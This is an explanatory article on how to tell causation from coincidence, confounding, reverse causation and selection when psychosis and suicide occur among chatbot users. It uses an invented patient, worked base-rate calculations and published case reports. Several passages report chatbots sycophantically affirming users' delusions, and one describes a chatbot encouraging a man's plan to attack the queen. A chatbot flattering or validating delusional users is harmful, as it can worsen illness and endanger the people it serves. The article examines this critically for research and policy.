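# Separating causation from selection when rare harms appear among hundreds of millions of chatbot users

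## What is claimed, and the five ways illness and chatbot use can occur together

AI-associated psychosis refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse while a person is using an AI chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that converses in ordinary language. The term describes timing, not cause, and is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychiatrists disagree about how often, if ever, the chatbot is responsible. Families who have sued chatbot companies since 2024 raise a similar question about suicide. Psychosis and suicide also occur in people who have never used a chatbot, so even many cases that follow heavy use do not establish whether chatbots are responsible.

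The number of users makes the problem harder. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to CTV News. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion in September. That may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which says that someone who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, can be counted twice. But even if a third of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 800 million people would remain, and in a group that large some people fall seriously ill every week regardless of any effect from chatbots.

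### The illnesses and the reports

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. The usual signs are delusions (roughly, beliefs that stay fixed despite all contrary evidence), hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, with little need for sleep. It is typical of bipolar disorder and can include delusions. A first psychotic episode often follows a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms and changed behaviour. In schizophrenia and related illnesses, the prodrome tends to occur in adolescence and early adulthood, which are also the ages when people use generative AI most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026).

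Any count of cases depends on how these terms are defined. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to a definition by Yeung and colleagues that includes any psychiatric symptom that starts or worsens after intense or prolonged chatbot use. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after such use has AI psychosis, even if they have no delusions and know that the worry is excessive. Counting this way could give a total many times larger than counting only delusions, even though what happened to the patients is the same. The published accounts mostly describe delusions. Hallucinations and disordered thought appear in them far less often, as Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*.

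Delusions about machines are old. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, a patient described in 1810 who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore not, by itself, a sign of anything new. In an August 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that conversing with a chatbot might itself set off delusions in people prone to them. According to PsyPost, there were no verified cases at the time, and he illustrated the idea with imagined ones, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. The hypothesis came before the cases, which counts somewhat in its favour, but also meant that clinicians and reporters had some idea what to look for.

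Press reports multiplied in mid-2025, and the phrases "AI psychosis" and "ChatGPT psychosis" spread with them. That August, Østergaard published a second editorial on the subject, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025). Later that year, Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot told her she was not crazy. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists this as the first published clinical case of new-onset AI-associated psychosis.

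### One patient, five explanations

Daniel, an invented patient, is a 22-year-old student. In March he starts talking to a chatbot late at night, at first about physics. By April he spends four or five hours a night talking to it, mostly about a pattern he has noticed in the bus timetables. In May he tells his sister that the pattern is a message meant for him and that the chatbot has confirmed it. He has almost stopped sleeping. Doctors admit him to a psychiatric ward with a first psychotic episode, and his chat logs show the chatbot agreeing with him at nearly every step.

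All this could be coincidence. Daniel might have fallen ill that May, just as severely, even if he had not spent the spring in long chats. The timetables in the logs prove little, because people form delusions from whatever surrounds them. Among enough heavy users, some will have a first episode after weeks of long chats, just as some people will after weeks of online poker.

Or the chats and the illness may have had a shared cause, which epidemiologists call confounding. Suppose Daniel began taking stimulants before his exams. They kept him awake when he had only the chatbot to talk to, and they separately triggered psychosis. He would have fallen ill even without the chatbot. Real cases often involve similar factors. The woman whom Pierre and colleagues described was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated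 by a chatbot* (2026) describes a patient who had turned to a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, so the drug could have led to both the conversations and the mania. Across a whole population, age is also a confounder, since young people use chatbots more and have more first episodes of psychosis.

Reverse causation means that the illness caused the chatbot use. In this version, Daniel's prodrome began in January. He was already withdrawn and suspicious and seeing patterns, and he could discuss them with the chatbot at three in the morning. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a similar case in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026). His patient with bipolar disorder takes many showers when manic, and the showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. People in the early stages of a first episode often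 ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), and chatbots can now take the place of search engines.

Selection into the count concerns how Daniel's case came to be noticed, not why he fell ill. His sister found the logs. His doctor, who had read about AI psychosis, asked about chatbots and wrote the answer in the notes. The poker player in the next bed fell ill the same week, but nobody recorded his hobby. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish hospital notes about harmful chatbot use to greater awareness among staff. He also believes that far more cases go undetected. Uneven detection can produce an association where none exists or hide a real one.

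The remaining possibility is that the long chats had a causal effect, so that without them Daniel would not have fallen ill in May, or would have been less ill. Authors most often mention sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, as the mechanism. Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that it combines with two others, the chatbot's imitation of the user's language and its production of endless material fitted to the user's ideas, in an "amplification spiral". The evidence they cite includes an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 users, which found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages and delusional content in more than 45% of all messages. The analysis is good evidence of what such conversations contain, but it can't show what would have happened to those 19 people without them.

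Sleep loss is a less dramatic mechanism but may matter as much. A chatbot is available all night, and the scoping review on mental health harms lists lost sleep and social withdrawal among the ways it might raise the risk of psychosis. If the chats cause the sleep loss, it is part of the causal effect, a step between the chats and the illness. If Daniel's insomnia came first and led to the chats, it is a case of confounding or, if it was an early symptom, of reverse causation. A note of insomnia in a medical record can fit any of the three, depending on the order of events.

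More than one of these explanations can be true of the same patient. Daniel's prodrome could have begun in January and drawn him to the chatbot. The chats could then have kept him awake and hardened his ideas, bringing on in May an episode that would otherwise have come in the autumn. His doctor could have linked the episode to the chatbot because of the headlines. Reverse causation, a causal effect and selection into the count would then all apply to his case. Olisaeloka and colleagues think a loop of this kind, in which vulnerability leads to intensive use and that use worsens the illness, is as plausible as a path that starts with the chatbot. Proof that Daniel was unwell in January would therefore refute the claim that the chatbot started his illness, but the chatbot could still have made it worse. Relapses are just as hard to interpret. The woman in the case reported by Pierre and colleagues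 fell ill again after going back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication.

### From one patient to rates

The causal explanation differs from the other four in its *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person under a different exposure (here, less chatbot use). If the chats had an effect, then with less chatbot use Daniel would have stayed well, or fallen ill later or less severely. If any of the other four fully explains his case, his illness would have been the same. Nobody can observe Daniel's spring with less chatbot use, so researchers compare groups of people instead, and for this they need rates.

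*Incidence* is the rate at which new cases occur in a population, usually given per 100,000 person-years. A person-year is one person observed for one year. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition at a given time or during a given period, however long ago it began. A user whose psychosis began in 2015 adds to the prevalence of psychosis among ChatGPT users today, even though ChatGPT cannot have started that illness. *Relative risk* is the incidence among exposed people divided by the incidence among unexposed people.

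The invented figures below describe a million adults over one year. "Exposed" means more than two hours of chatbot use a day.

| | First psychotic episode | No episode | Total | Incidence per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 60 | 99,940 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Unexposed | 270 | 899,730 | 900,000 | 30 |

The relative risk is 60 divided by 30, or 2, but heavy use doubles the risk only if the same 100,000 heavy users would have had 30 episodes with lighter use. In that case, the chatbots account for the other 30. But perhaps the heavy users would have had 60 anyway, because more of them take stimulants or sleep badly. Perhaps 27 of the 60 became heavy users only because they were already falling ill. If those 27 are counted in the lower row, where they would otherwise have been, both rows show about 33 episodes per 100,000 people. Or perhaps doctors found every case among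 the heavy users and only half of the cases among everyone else, in which case the lower row should show 540 cases and the two rates are equal.

Even if heavy use doubles the risk, about 30 of the 60 heavy users who fell ill would have done so anyway. Their heavy use would be a coincidence, yet each would have a chat history as striking as Daniel's. Chance can also create a gap between the rows when numbers are small. Six cases when three are expected is weak evidence of anything, but 60 when 30 are expected is hard to attribute to chance.

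### Who holds what

Østergaard is the most prominent of the clinicians who think that patients should not wait for proof. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested the hypothesis. He has since argued that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, although he and his colleagues stress that their own study of patient records does not document direct causation. These statements are consistent, because telling a patient with schizophrenia to be careful has little downside and is sensible on much weaker evidence than a finding of causation would need. He also wants central regulation of chatbots, and the case for that depends more on how large the effect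 is and whom it affects.

Other authors hold that chatbots mostly amplify an existing illness or a vulnerability to it. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors, though he adds that nobody knows for sure. Augustin and colleagues use a distinction from Flathers and colleagues between the chatbot as "amplifier", which worsens existing symptoms, and as "catalyst", which brings on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) treats the chatbot as part of the context that shapes a psychotic experience, and explicitly makes no causal claim.

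Amplifying an illness is a causal effect. If a chatbot makes an episode worse or brings it on earlier, it caused that part of the harm. Those who say chatbots only amplify illness are therefore closer to Østergaard than the headlines suggest, since his hypothesis was always about people prone to delusions. The real disagreement is over catalyst cases. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a possible one, a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He could have been vulnerable without a diagnosis, and an account like this cannot show whether he was.

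Nielsen and Osler are the most sceptical. They reject the term "AI psychosis" because it groups different disorders together just because they share a topic. They also reject "AI-induced psychosis", arguing that psychiatric causes are rarely as simple as "induced" implies and that one might as well speak of "job loss psychosis". Their objection to the name is fair, but it is weaker as an argument against causation, since a cause need not act alone. If a person would have stayed well had they kept their job, losing it was a cause of the illness, even if other factors were also needed.

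Nielsen and Osler also make an empirical argument: so many people use chatbots that, if these could produce psychosis from nothing, one might expect significantly higher rates of clinical incidents. They don't say how much higher, and the increase could be small. If heavy use truly doubles the risk in the invented table, the incidence in the whole million is 33 per 100,000 instead of 30. A rise of a tenth could easily go unnoticed in hospital statistics, especially if it built up over several years. The argument is evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect on a minority, and they themselves accept that chatbots may trigger or worsen problems that people already have.

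## Stating which effect is being asked about

"Do chatbots cause psychosis?" combines several questions, which may have different answers depending on what counts as harm, what counts as chatbot use, and what the person would be doing instead.

### Four possible outcomes

The most serious claim is that a chatbot can cause a first psychotic episode in someone who would otherwise never have had one. Each such episode adds to the incidence of psychosis, and the excess remains no matter how long researchers follow the users.

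A chatbot might also bring forward an episode that was coming anyway. If Daniel, the invented student, fell ill in May instead of the autumn, a study ending in August would count him as an extra case, but a study ending in December would not. Suppose 100,000 people would have 30 first episodes this year and 30 next year without heavy chatbot use, and heavy use moves ten of next year's episodes into this year. The relative risk is then 40/30, or 1.33, this year, but 1 over the two years. The ten people still lose months of good health, but this is a different harm from ten additional illnesses.

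If a chatbot makes an episode worse or longer, the number of first episodes stays the same, so a study of incidence will miss the harm, though it might show up in days in hospital or in relapses. A person with schizophrenia who relapses has a new episode but not a new illness, so researchers have to say which of the two they are counting. "AI-associated psychosis" covers both new and worsening symptoms. A total based on it mixes new illnesses with the worsening of existing ones, so researchers can't compare it directly with the usual incidence of first episodes.

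Finally, the illness might have been the same except for the subject of the delusion. People form delusions from whatever surrounds them, so delusions about chatbots should become more common as more people use chatbots, even if psychosis does not.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

Catalyst and amplifier are two of the four roles in a typology by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous. The other two are coauthor and object. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains them all in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The last column below adds what each role implies for incidence.

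| Role | What happens | Number of first episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | Rises, at least for a time |
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions | Unchanged, though relapses may rise |
| Coauthor | The chatbot encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time | Unchanged by this role alone |
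| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | Unchanged by this role alone |

Torous illustrates the object role with a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot. His amplifier example is a patient managing an established illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. For the coauthor role, he cites the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. Even if that man would have been just as ill without the chatbot, he might have stayed at home. The harm in such a case is the act, which would not appear in statistics on psychosis.

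The boundary between catalyst and amplifier is less clear than the table suggests. Lehrer's blog post *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* describes the amplifier as worsening "pre-existing or prodromal symptoms". Some people with seemingly prodromal symptoms never have a psychotic episode. If a chatbot worsened one of these people's symptoms into psychosis, it would also have added a first episode. On this wider definition, amplifiers can raise incidence too.

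"Catalyst" has a similar problem. The definition in the table depends on the patient's history, but elsewhere in the interview Torous describes a catalyst case as one where the person "was not likely to develop the illness". If Daniel's prodrome began in January, he fits the definition because he had no history of psychosis, but he doesn't fit the description. The description is closer to the causal question but much harder to check against a medical record.

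A person can also fit more than one role. If someone believes that a chatbot is conscious, the chatbot is the object of a delusion, but weeks of conversation with it may also have caused the belief. Daniel's delusion is about bus timetables, not the chatbot, but the chatbot may still have made him ill. Knowing whether a delusion is about AI therefore does little to show whether AI caused it.

The choice of which diagnoses to count also matters. Augustin and colleagues suggest that catalyst cases may have more in common with conspiracy beliefs, or with the way people come to think inside a cult, than with schizophrenia. Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, which starts suddenly and often clears up within weeks. If they are right, a study that counted only schizophrenia would miss many of these cases.

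Torous says he is comfortable calling the catalyst role "very rare" and thinks the other three are more common. His impression comes from hospitals and clinics, where patients are not blaming AI when they arrive. This is some evidence against a large catalyst effect but not against the other harms, and patients may not recognise the cause of their illness.

### Which kind of use

Any chatbot use is the easiest exposure to measure and probably the least informative. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Suppose that 57% of the million adults in the previous section's invented table use a chatbot, and that only the 100,000 heavy users have a raised risk, double that of non-users. All users together would have 201 first episodes, or about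 35 per 100,000, which is about 18% above the rate of 30 among non-users.

Intensive use is a better choice if long conversations are the suspected danger, but it needs a threshold, and the result can depend on where that threshold is set. Parikh and colleagues think that chatbots might be beneficial at moderate levels of use and harmful at extremes. In that case, half an hour a day could lower the risk of an illness while five hours could raise it, and a study that grouped both levels of use together might find no effect.

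Exposure can also be measured by things other than hours of use. Torous says that reported harm is often accompanied by conversations of thousands of messages, the belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice instead of text. But the belief in sentience could itself be an early delusion. A study that used it to define exposure might therefore count part of the illness as exposure, and could find an association even if chatbots were harmless.

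A third possible exposure is companionship. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of its prevalence from 2% to 24%, for a category that also includes emotional support and advice about relationships. A nightly romance with a chatbot and an occasional question about a difficult colleague are unlikely to carry the same risk. A researcher might also choose a particular model version as the exposure, such as one that users had found unusually flattering.

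### Compared with what

Environmental researchers face the same choices with noise and air pollution. *Identifying the PECO*, by Morgan, Whaley and colleagues, recommends stating the population, exposure, comparator and outcome, and shows how the choice of comparator depends on what is already known. When little is known about a noise, researchers can ask how each additional 10 decibels affects hearing. Once they know more, they can compare workers exposed to noise above and below 80 decibels, or ask what effect a new road surface would have if it made streets 20 decibels quieter. For chatbots, the equivalent questions would be how each additional hour of daily use affects users, how people who use a chatbot for more than two hours a day compare with those who use it less, and what effect making a chatbot less flattering would have.

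Most people who ask whether chatbots cause psychosis are probably comparing using a chatbot with not using one. But a person who gives up a chatbot does something else with those hours, which might be sleeping, seeing friends, using a search engine, or reading a forum whose members share the same suspicions. Dohnány and colleagues note that people often turn to chatbots because they are isolated or face long waits for therapy, so for some the alternative is to be alone and untreated. Parikh and colleagues, who outline a study of adolescent depression, list displacement of other activities among its main difficulties.

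The same chatbot can correctly be said to cause or prevent harm, depending on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a group of isolated people would have 40 first episodes per 100,000 person-years with their present chatbot, 30 with a less flattering one, and 50 if they spent the same hours on conspiracy forums. The present chatbot then causes ten episodes per 100,000 person-years compared with the less flattering one, and prevents ten compared with the forums.

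Whether chatbots help or harm can also depend on the outcome being measured. Dohnány and colleagues report that some users say a chatbot made them happier or reduced their suicidal thoughts. They also cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly because of a subset of very isolated participants. Fewer suicidal thoughts may not mean fewer deaths, but chatbots could prevent some suicides and also bring on some psychotic episodes. A single verdict on whether they are "safe" would hide both effects.

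The most useful comparison depends on the decision. A psychiatrist who advises a patient to stop using a chatbot needs to know what the patient will do instead. A company deciding how agreeable to make its next model, or a regulator who wants to limit flattery, needs a comparison with a less flattering chatbot. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that chatbots with safeguards might reduce harm if they could detect early psychotic ideas, avoid sycophancy and direct users to human help. That could be true even if present chatbots are worse than no chatbot.

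### One name for many exposures

Even with the comparison settled, "chatbot use" covers more than one treatment. To estimate an effect, epidemiologists usually assume that differences within an exposure do not affect the outcome, an assumption called consistency. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula, so starting to breastfeed has no single effect on a baby's weight at three months.

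Companies update chatbots, sometimes in the middle of a study. After public criticism, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5. Users complained that it was cold, and according to Nielsen and Osler, the company made it friendlier again within weeks. Someone who spent the same three hours a night on ChatGPT throughout that period still had more than one exposure.

Products also differ at any one time. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how often medical AI models that interpret images gave in to a user's biased suggestions. The best proprietary model had a sycophancy rate of about 46%, and many specialised medical models exceeded 95%. The test did not involve delusions, but differences that large make it risky to treat all chatbots as equivalent.

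Variation between users is harder to handle, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Over ten turns, each copy's paranoia increased the other's. No humans took part, so the experiment cannot show how a person would react. But if chatbots respond to real users in the same way, people already falling ill get a more dangerous exposure than healthy people do. A count of delusional replies in Daniel's logs would then partly measure how ill he already was.

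Researchers can deal with this in two ways. They can ignore differences that do not alter the effect on the outcome, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains. This presumably covers a new colour scheme, though probably not a change in agreeableness. They can also estimate an average effect across the versions people actually use. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to identify such an effect, including when the researcher has created the versions by cutting a continuous measure at a threshold. For example, "more than two hours a day" covers both three hours and nine. The average depends on the mix of versions, however, so a result for the ChatGPT of early 2025 may not hold for its successors.

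When a chatbot's replies adapt to the user, the simplest solution is to define the exposure as a named product with stated settings. The replies are then part of how the exposure affects the user, as is any sleep the user loses because of it.

Epidemiologists disagree about how precisely an effect must be defined. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of obesity on mortality is too vague to estimate, because losing weight through exercise may affect mortality differently from losing it through liposuction. The paper argues against this rule because obesity could no longer count as a cause, and epidemiologists would study only interventions. This objection seems right for a first warning about chatbots, since a strong association between heavy use and psychosis would deserve attention before anyone knew which feature was responsible.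 But Hernán and Taubman have the better case when the question is what to change, because shorter chats and less flattering chats might prevent very different numbers of episodes.

### A complete question

A complete question states the population, exposure, comparison, outcome and period. The example below is about first episodes in people who already use one product heavily. It covers whatever model versions the company offers during the year, and compares present use with a reduction that people could plausibly make. The diagnoses would include short-lived psychotic disorders and would be made by psychiatrists who do not know how much anyone used the chatbot. Some of the people may already be in a prodrome, but that does not bias the comparison, because the question compares the same people under two conditions. The later date helps to distinguish episodes that would not otherwise have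 happened from those that only happened sooner.

> The population is all adults in Denmark aged 18 to 35 who have never had a psychotic episode and who averaged more than two hours a day on ChatGPT in the last three months of 2026. If they all kept up that level of use throughout 2027, how many per 100,000 would have a first psychotic episode by the end of 2027, and by the end of 2029? How many would by each date if they all instead used ChatGPT for less than half an hour a day throughout 2027 and spent the time saved as they chose?

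## Working out how many cases to expect without any effect

The answer to the question about Danish ChatGPT users depends on how many first episodes of psychosis they would have if they used the chatbot much less. The ordinary incidence of psychosis gives a rough estimate. Epidemiologists multiply such a rate by the number of people and the time observed to get an *expected count*, here the number of cases that would occur among users if chatbots had no effect. The calculation has four steps.

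1. Choose a base rate, which is the incidence of the illness in people whose risk chatbots have not changed.
2. Match it to the users' ages, sex and countries.
3. Multiply it by the users' person-years.
4. Work out how many of the resulting cases would fall close to chatbot use by coincidence.

### A first estimate for psychosis

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined 44 estimates of how often adults under 65 have a first episode of any psychotic disorder, and found a pooled incidence of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. If it kept that many for a year and the pooled rate applied to all of them, we would expect about 239,000 new cases that year (900 million × 26.6 / 100,000), or about 4,600 a week.

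The number of users grew, however, reaching 1.2 billion in September, seven months later. If it grew steadily, the average over those months was 1.05 billion, which gives about 610 million person-years and 163,000 expected cases. Using the September figure for the whole period would give 186,000. Duplicate accounts reduce the expected number of cases in proportion to their share of all accounts, but Radar Digital notes that there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. The rest of this section uses the round figure of 900 million people for one year.

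The number of these cases that would seem connected to a chatbot depends on how close together the illness and the use have to be. Weekly users have, by definition, used ChatGPT in the past week, so nearly all of the 239,000 would have used it within a week of falling ill. If we assume that a third of users talk to a chatbot every day, about 80,000 people a year would fall ill within a day of a chat by chance.

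A stricter definition still leaves many coincidences. Suppose that 5% of users spend more than two hours a day with the chatbot for one month each year, and that families suspect the chatbot whenever a first episode begins in that month or the next. Chance alone would then produce 239,000 × 0.05 × 2/12, or about 2,000 such cases a year, many of which would look much like Daniel's.

Multiplying the shares assumes that falling ill does not affect how much people use a chatbot. If people in a prodrome were three times as likely as others to use one intensively in a given month, we would expect about 6,000 cases instead of 2,000, even if the chatbot caused none of them. The estimate of 2,000 therefore accounts for coincidence but not for reverse causation, in which early illness leads people to use chatbots more.

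### The same calculation for suicide

The World Health Organization's most recent suicide estimates are for 2021 (WHO, *Suicide data*). *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (International Association for Suicide Prevention, 2025) gives them as 727,000 deaths and a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 900 million users would have about 80,000 suicides a year, or 1,500 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. If a third of users talk to a chatbot daily, about 27,000 of those yearly deaths would be among daily users.

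These figures are probably too low. The rate of 8.9 is age-standardised, which means that statisticians have adjusted it to a fixed mix of ages to compare countries and years. It also covers young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely have a ChatGPT account. About three quarters of the world's people are 15 or older. If nearly all of the 727,000 suicides were in that group, its rate was about 12 per 100,000, which raises the expected count among 900 million users to about 110,000.

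The expected number of deaths also depends on where users live. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to all 900 million users, these rates would give 36,000 and 104,000 deaths a year. WHO's estimates cover 183 countries, but only 86 have death records good enough to use directly. WHO relies on models for the other 97, where about 61% of suicides occur. It also warns that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. A family may be sure that a death was a suicide even though the official count excludes it, so a list of cases reported by families can include deaths that are missing from the base rate.

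Suicide attempts need a separate base rate. WHO cites indications that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. On that basis, the expected count including attempts would be more than 1.6 million a year.

The WHO figures stop in 2021, which is partly an advantage. ChatGPT did not exist then, so the base rate cannot include any deaths it caused. A base rate from 2026 would include any such deaths, so comparing users with it would hide part of any effect. The studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed have the same advantage, because they were all published by the end of 2017.

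### How the choice of base rate changes the answer

The pooled rate for psychosis has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7, which corresponds to between 198,000 and 285,000 expected cases. This interval describes uncertainty about the average across studies, and the rates in individual studies vary far more. The table applies several rates from the same review to 900 million people, as if each rate held for all of them. "Non-affective" disorders are those, such as schizophrenia, that are not part of mania or depression.

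| Base rate from Jongsma and colleagues | Per 100,000 person-years | Expected new cases a year among 900 million people |
|---|---|---|
| All psychotic disorders, pooled | 26.6 | 239,000 |
| All psychotic disorders, lowest estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 57,000 |
| All psychotic disorders, highest estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 810,000 |
| Ages 18 to 24, in a study of six countries | 44.2 | 398,000 |
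| Ages 60 to 64, in the same study | 5.5 | 50,000 |
| Non-affective disorders, first-contact studies | 17.4 | 157,000 |
| Non-affective disorders, population registers | 90.9 | 818,000 |

Age is the easiest difference to adjust for. Researchers multiply the number of users in each age group by that group's rate and add the results. If half of all users had the rate of 18-to-24-year-olds and the other half had the pooled rate, the expected count would be about 319,000, a third higher than the first estimate. Sex matters too, as the incidence among men was 1.44 times that among women. The review left out people under 18 and over 64, so researchers need another source for those groups' rates.

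Matching by country is harder, because 140 of the 177 studies in the review took place in Europe, 11 in Asia and two in Africa. ChatGPT's users are becoming "more global and more diverse", according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Jongsma and colleagues found similar pooled rates in richer and poorer countries, but had too few studies from poorer countries to compare the two formally. *Reprioritising global mental health* calls it a common misconception that psychosis is about equally frequent everywhere. It cites the INTREPID research programme, which found that rates of untreated psychosis varied about threefold between sites in Nigeria, India and Trinidad.

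The last two rows of the table differ in how researchers found the cases. First-contact studies count people who come to a particular service for the first time, while population registers cover every contact with a whole health system. The register rate for non-affective disorders is more than three times the pooled rate for *all* psychotic disorders, which include non-affective ones. That would be impossible within one population, so different places and methods must explain it. The register rate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 34.5 to 237.5.

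For chatbots, the base rate should come from the same kind of case-finding as the count of cases among users. Hospital admissions among users should be compared with hospital admissions in the general population. A list of cases noticed by relatives will include people who never saw a doctor, so its base rate has to include untreated illness.

Counting relapses makes an even larger difference. The psychosis rates so far cover only first episodes. If 0.5% of users had a psychotic disorder and a fifth of them relapsed each year, there would be 900,000 relapses among 900 million users. Both percentages are invented, but *Reprioritising global mental health* reports that global reviews put lifetime prevalence at just under 1% at most, which makes the first a reasonable guess. A count that mixes first episodes with relapses could be several times the first-episode base rate even if chatbots caused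 none of the cases. A count of people who show signs of illness in a given week, such as OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of users, should be compared with prevalence rather than incidence.

### Rates were changing before chatbots

A base rate from before ChatGPT can also be out of date. Daniel Myran and colleagues studied health records for more than 12 million people in Ontario, Canada. They found that the annual incidence of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose 60% between 1997 and 2023, from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000, as Liu reports in *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*.

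ChatGPT appeared only near the end of the 26 years, though someone who saw only the two endpoints and knew that teenagers use chatbots a lot might suspect a connection. According to the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*, the rise began with people born in the 1980s, most of whom were over 30 when ChatGPT was released. Myran considers substance use, including cannabis and stimulants, a leading possible explanation, according to Pharmacy Times' *Psychiatric Disorders Have Increased in More Recent Birth Cohorts, Study Suggests* (2026). The university also mentions older parents and earlier diagnosis.

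The Ontario figures are not directly comparable with the pooled rate. They cover only non-affective disorders, so they leave out mania and depression with psychotic symptoms. They come from both hospital and outpatient records, which tend to yield more cases than first-contact studies. A case counts as new if the person had no such diagnosis in the previous five years, so the figures could include older patients who relapsed after a long gap in care, though this can hardly matter for teenagers.

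The trend also differed by age and diagnosis. Among people aged 21 to 50, incidence was stable or falling, according to HealthDay (2026). Unspecified psychosis was 2.89 times as common among people born in 2000 to 2004 as among those born in 1975 to 1979, but schizophrenia and closely related disorders were only 1.32 times as common. Because the rise was concentrated in the unspecified category, it could partly reflect changes in how doctors diagnose. Myran and colleagues acknowledge that greater awareness may have contributed, but argue that it would matter less than for milder conditions because psychosis is usually so severe.

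Psychosis diagnoses also became more common in northern Finland. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* reports that 1.01% of people born there in 1966 had been diagnosed with psychosis by age 27, compared with 1.90% of those born in 1986. The younger group turned 27 in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released.

For ten million users aged 14 to 20, Ontario's 1997 rate gives 6,250 expected cases a year and its 2023 rate gives 9,970. Comparing 2023 cases with the 1997 rate would therefore show 3,720 "extra" cases that have little or nothing to do with chatbots. Even the 2023 rate may be too low for 2026. The rate rose by an average of about 1.8% a year from 1997 to 2023, and three more years at that pace would bring it to about 105 per 100,000. Any comparison of psychosis rates before and after a chatbot's release has the same problem.

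### One attempt to count AI psychosis

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes how the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed his blog's readers to estimate how common AI psychosis is. He did not tell them the subject in advance, so that people with a case to report would not be more likely to take part. The main question was whether the respondent or anyone close to them, defined as their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in total.

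To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 such contacts, for a total of 623,400 people. Dividing by 77 gives about one case per 8,000 people. Reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this figure as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He then sorted the 66 cases that respondents had described clearly enough. Six did not seem psychotic at all; some of these people were treating a chatbot as a romantic partner. The other 60 fell into four groups.

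| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd ideas short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

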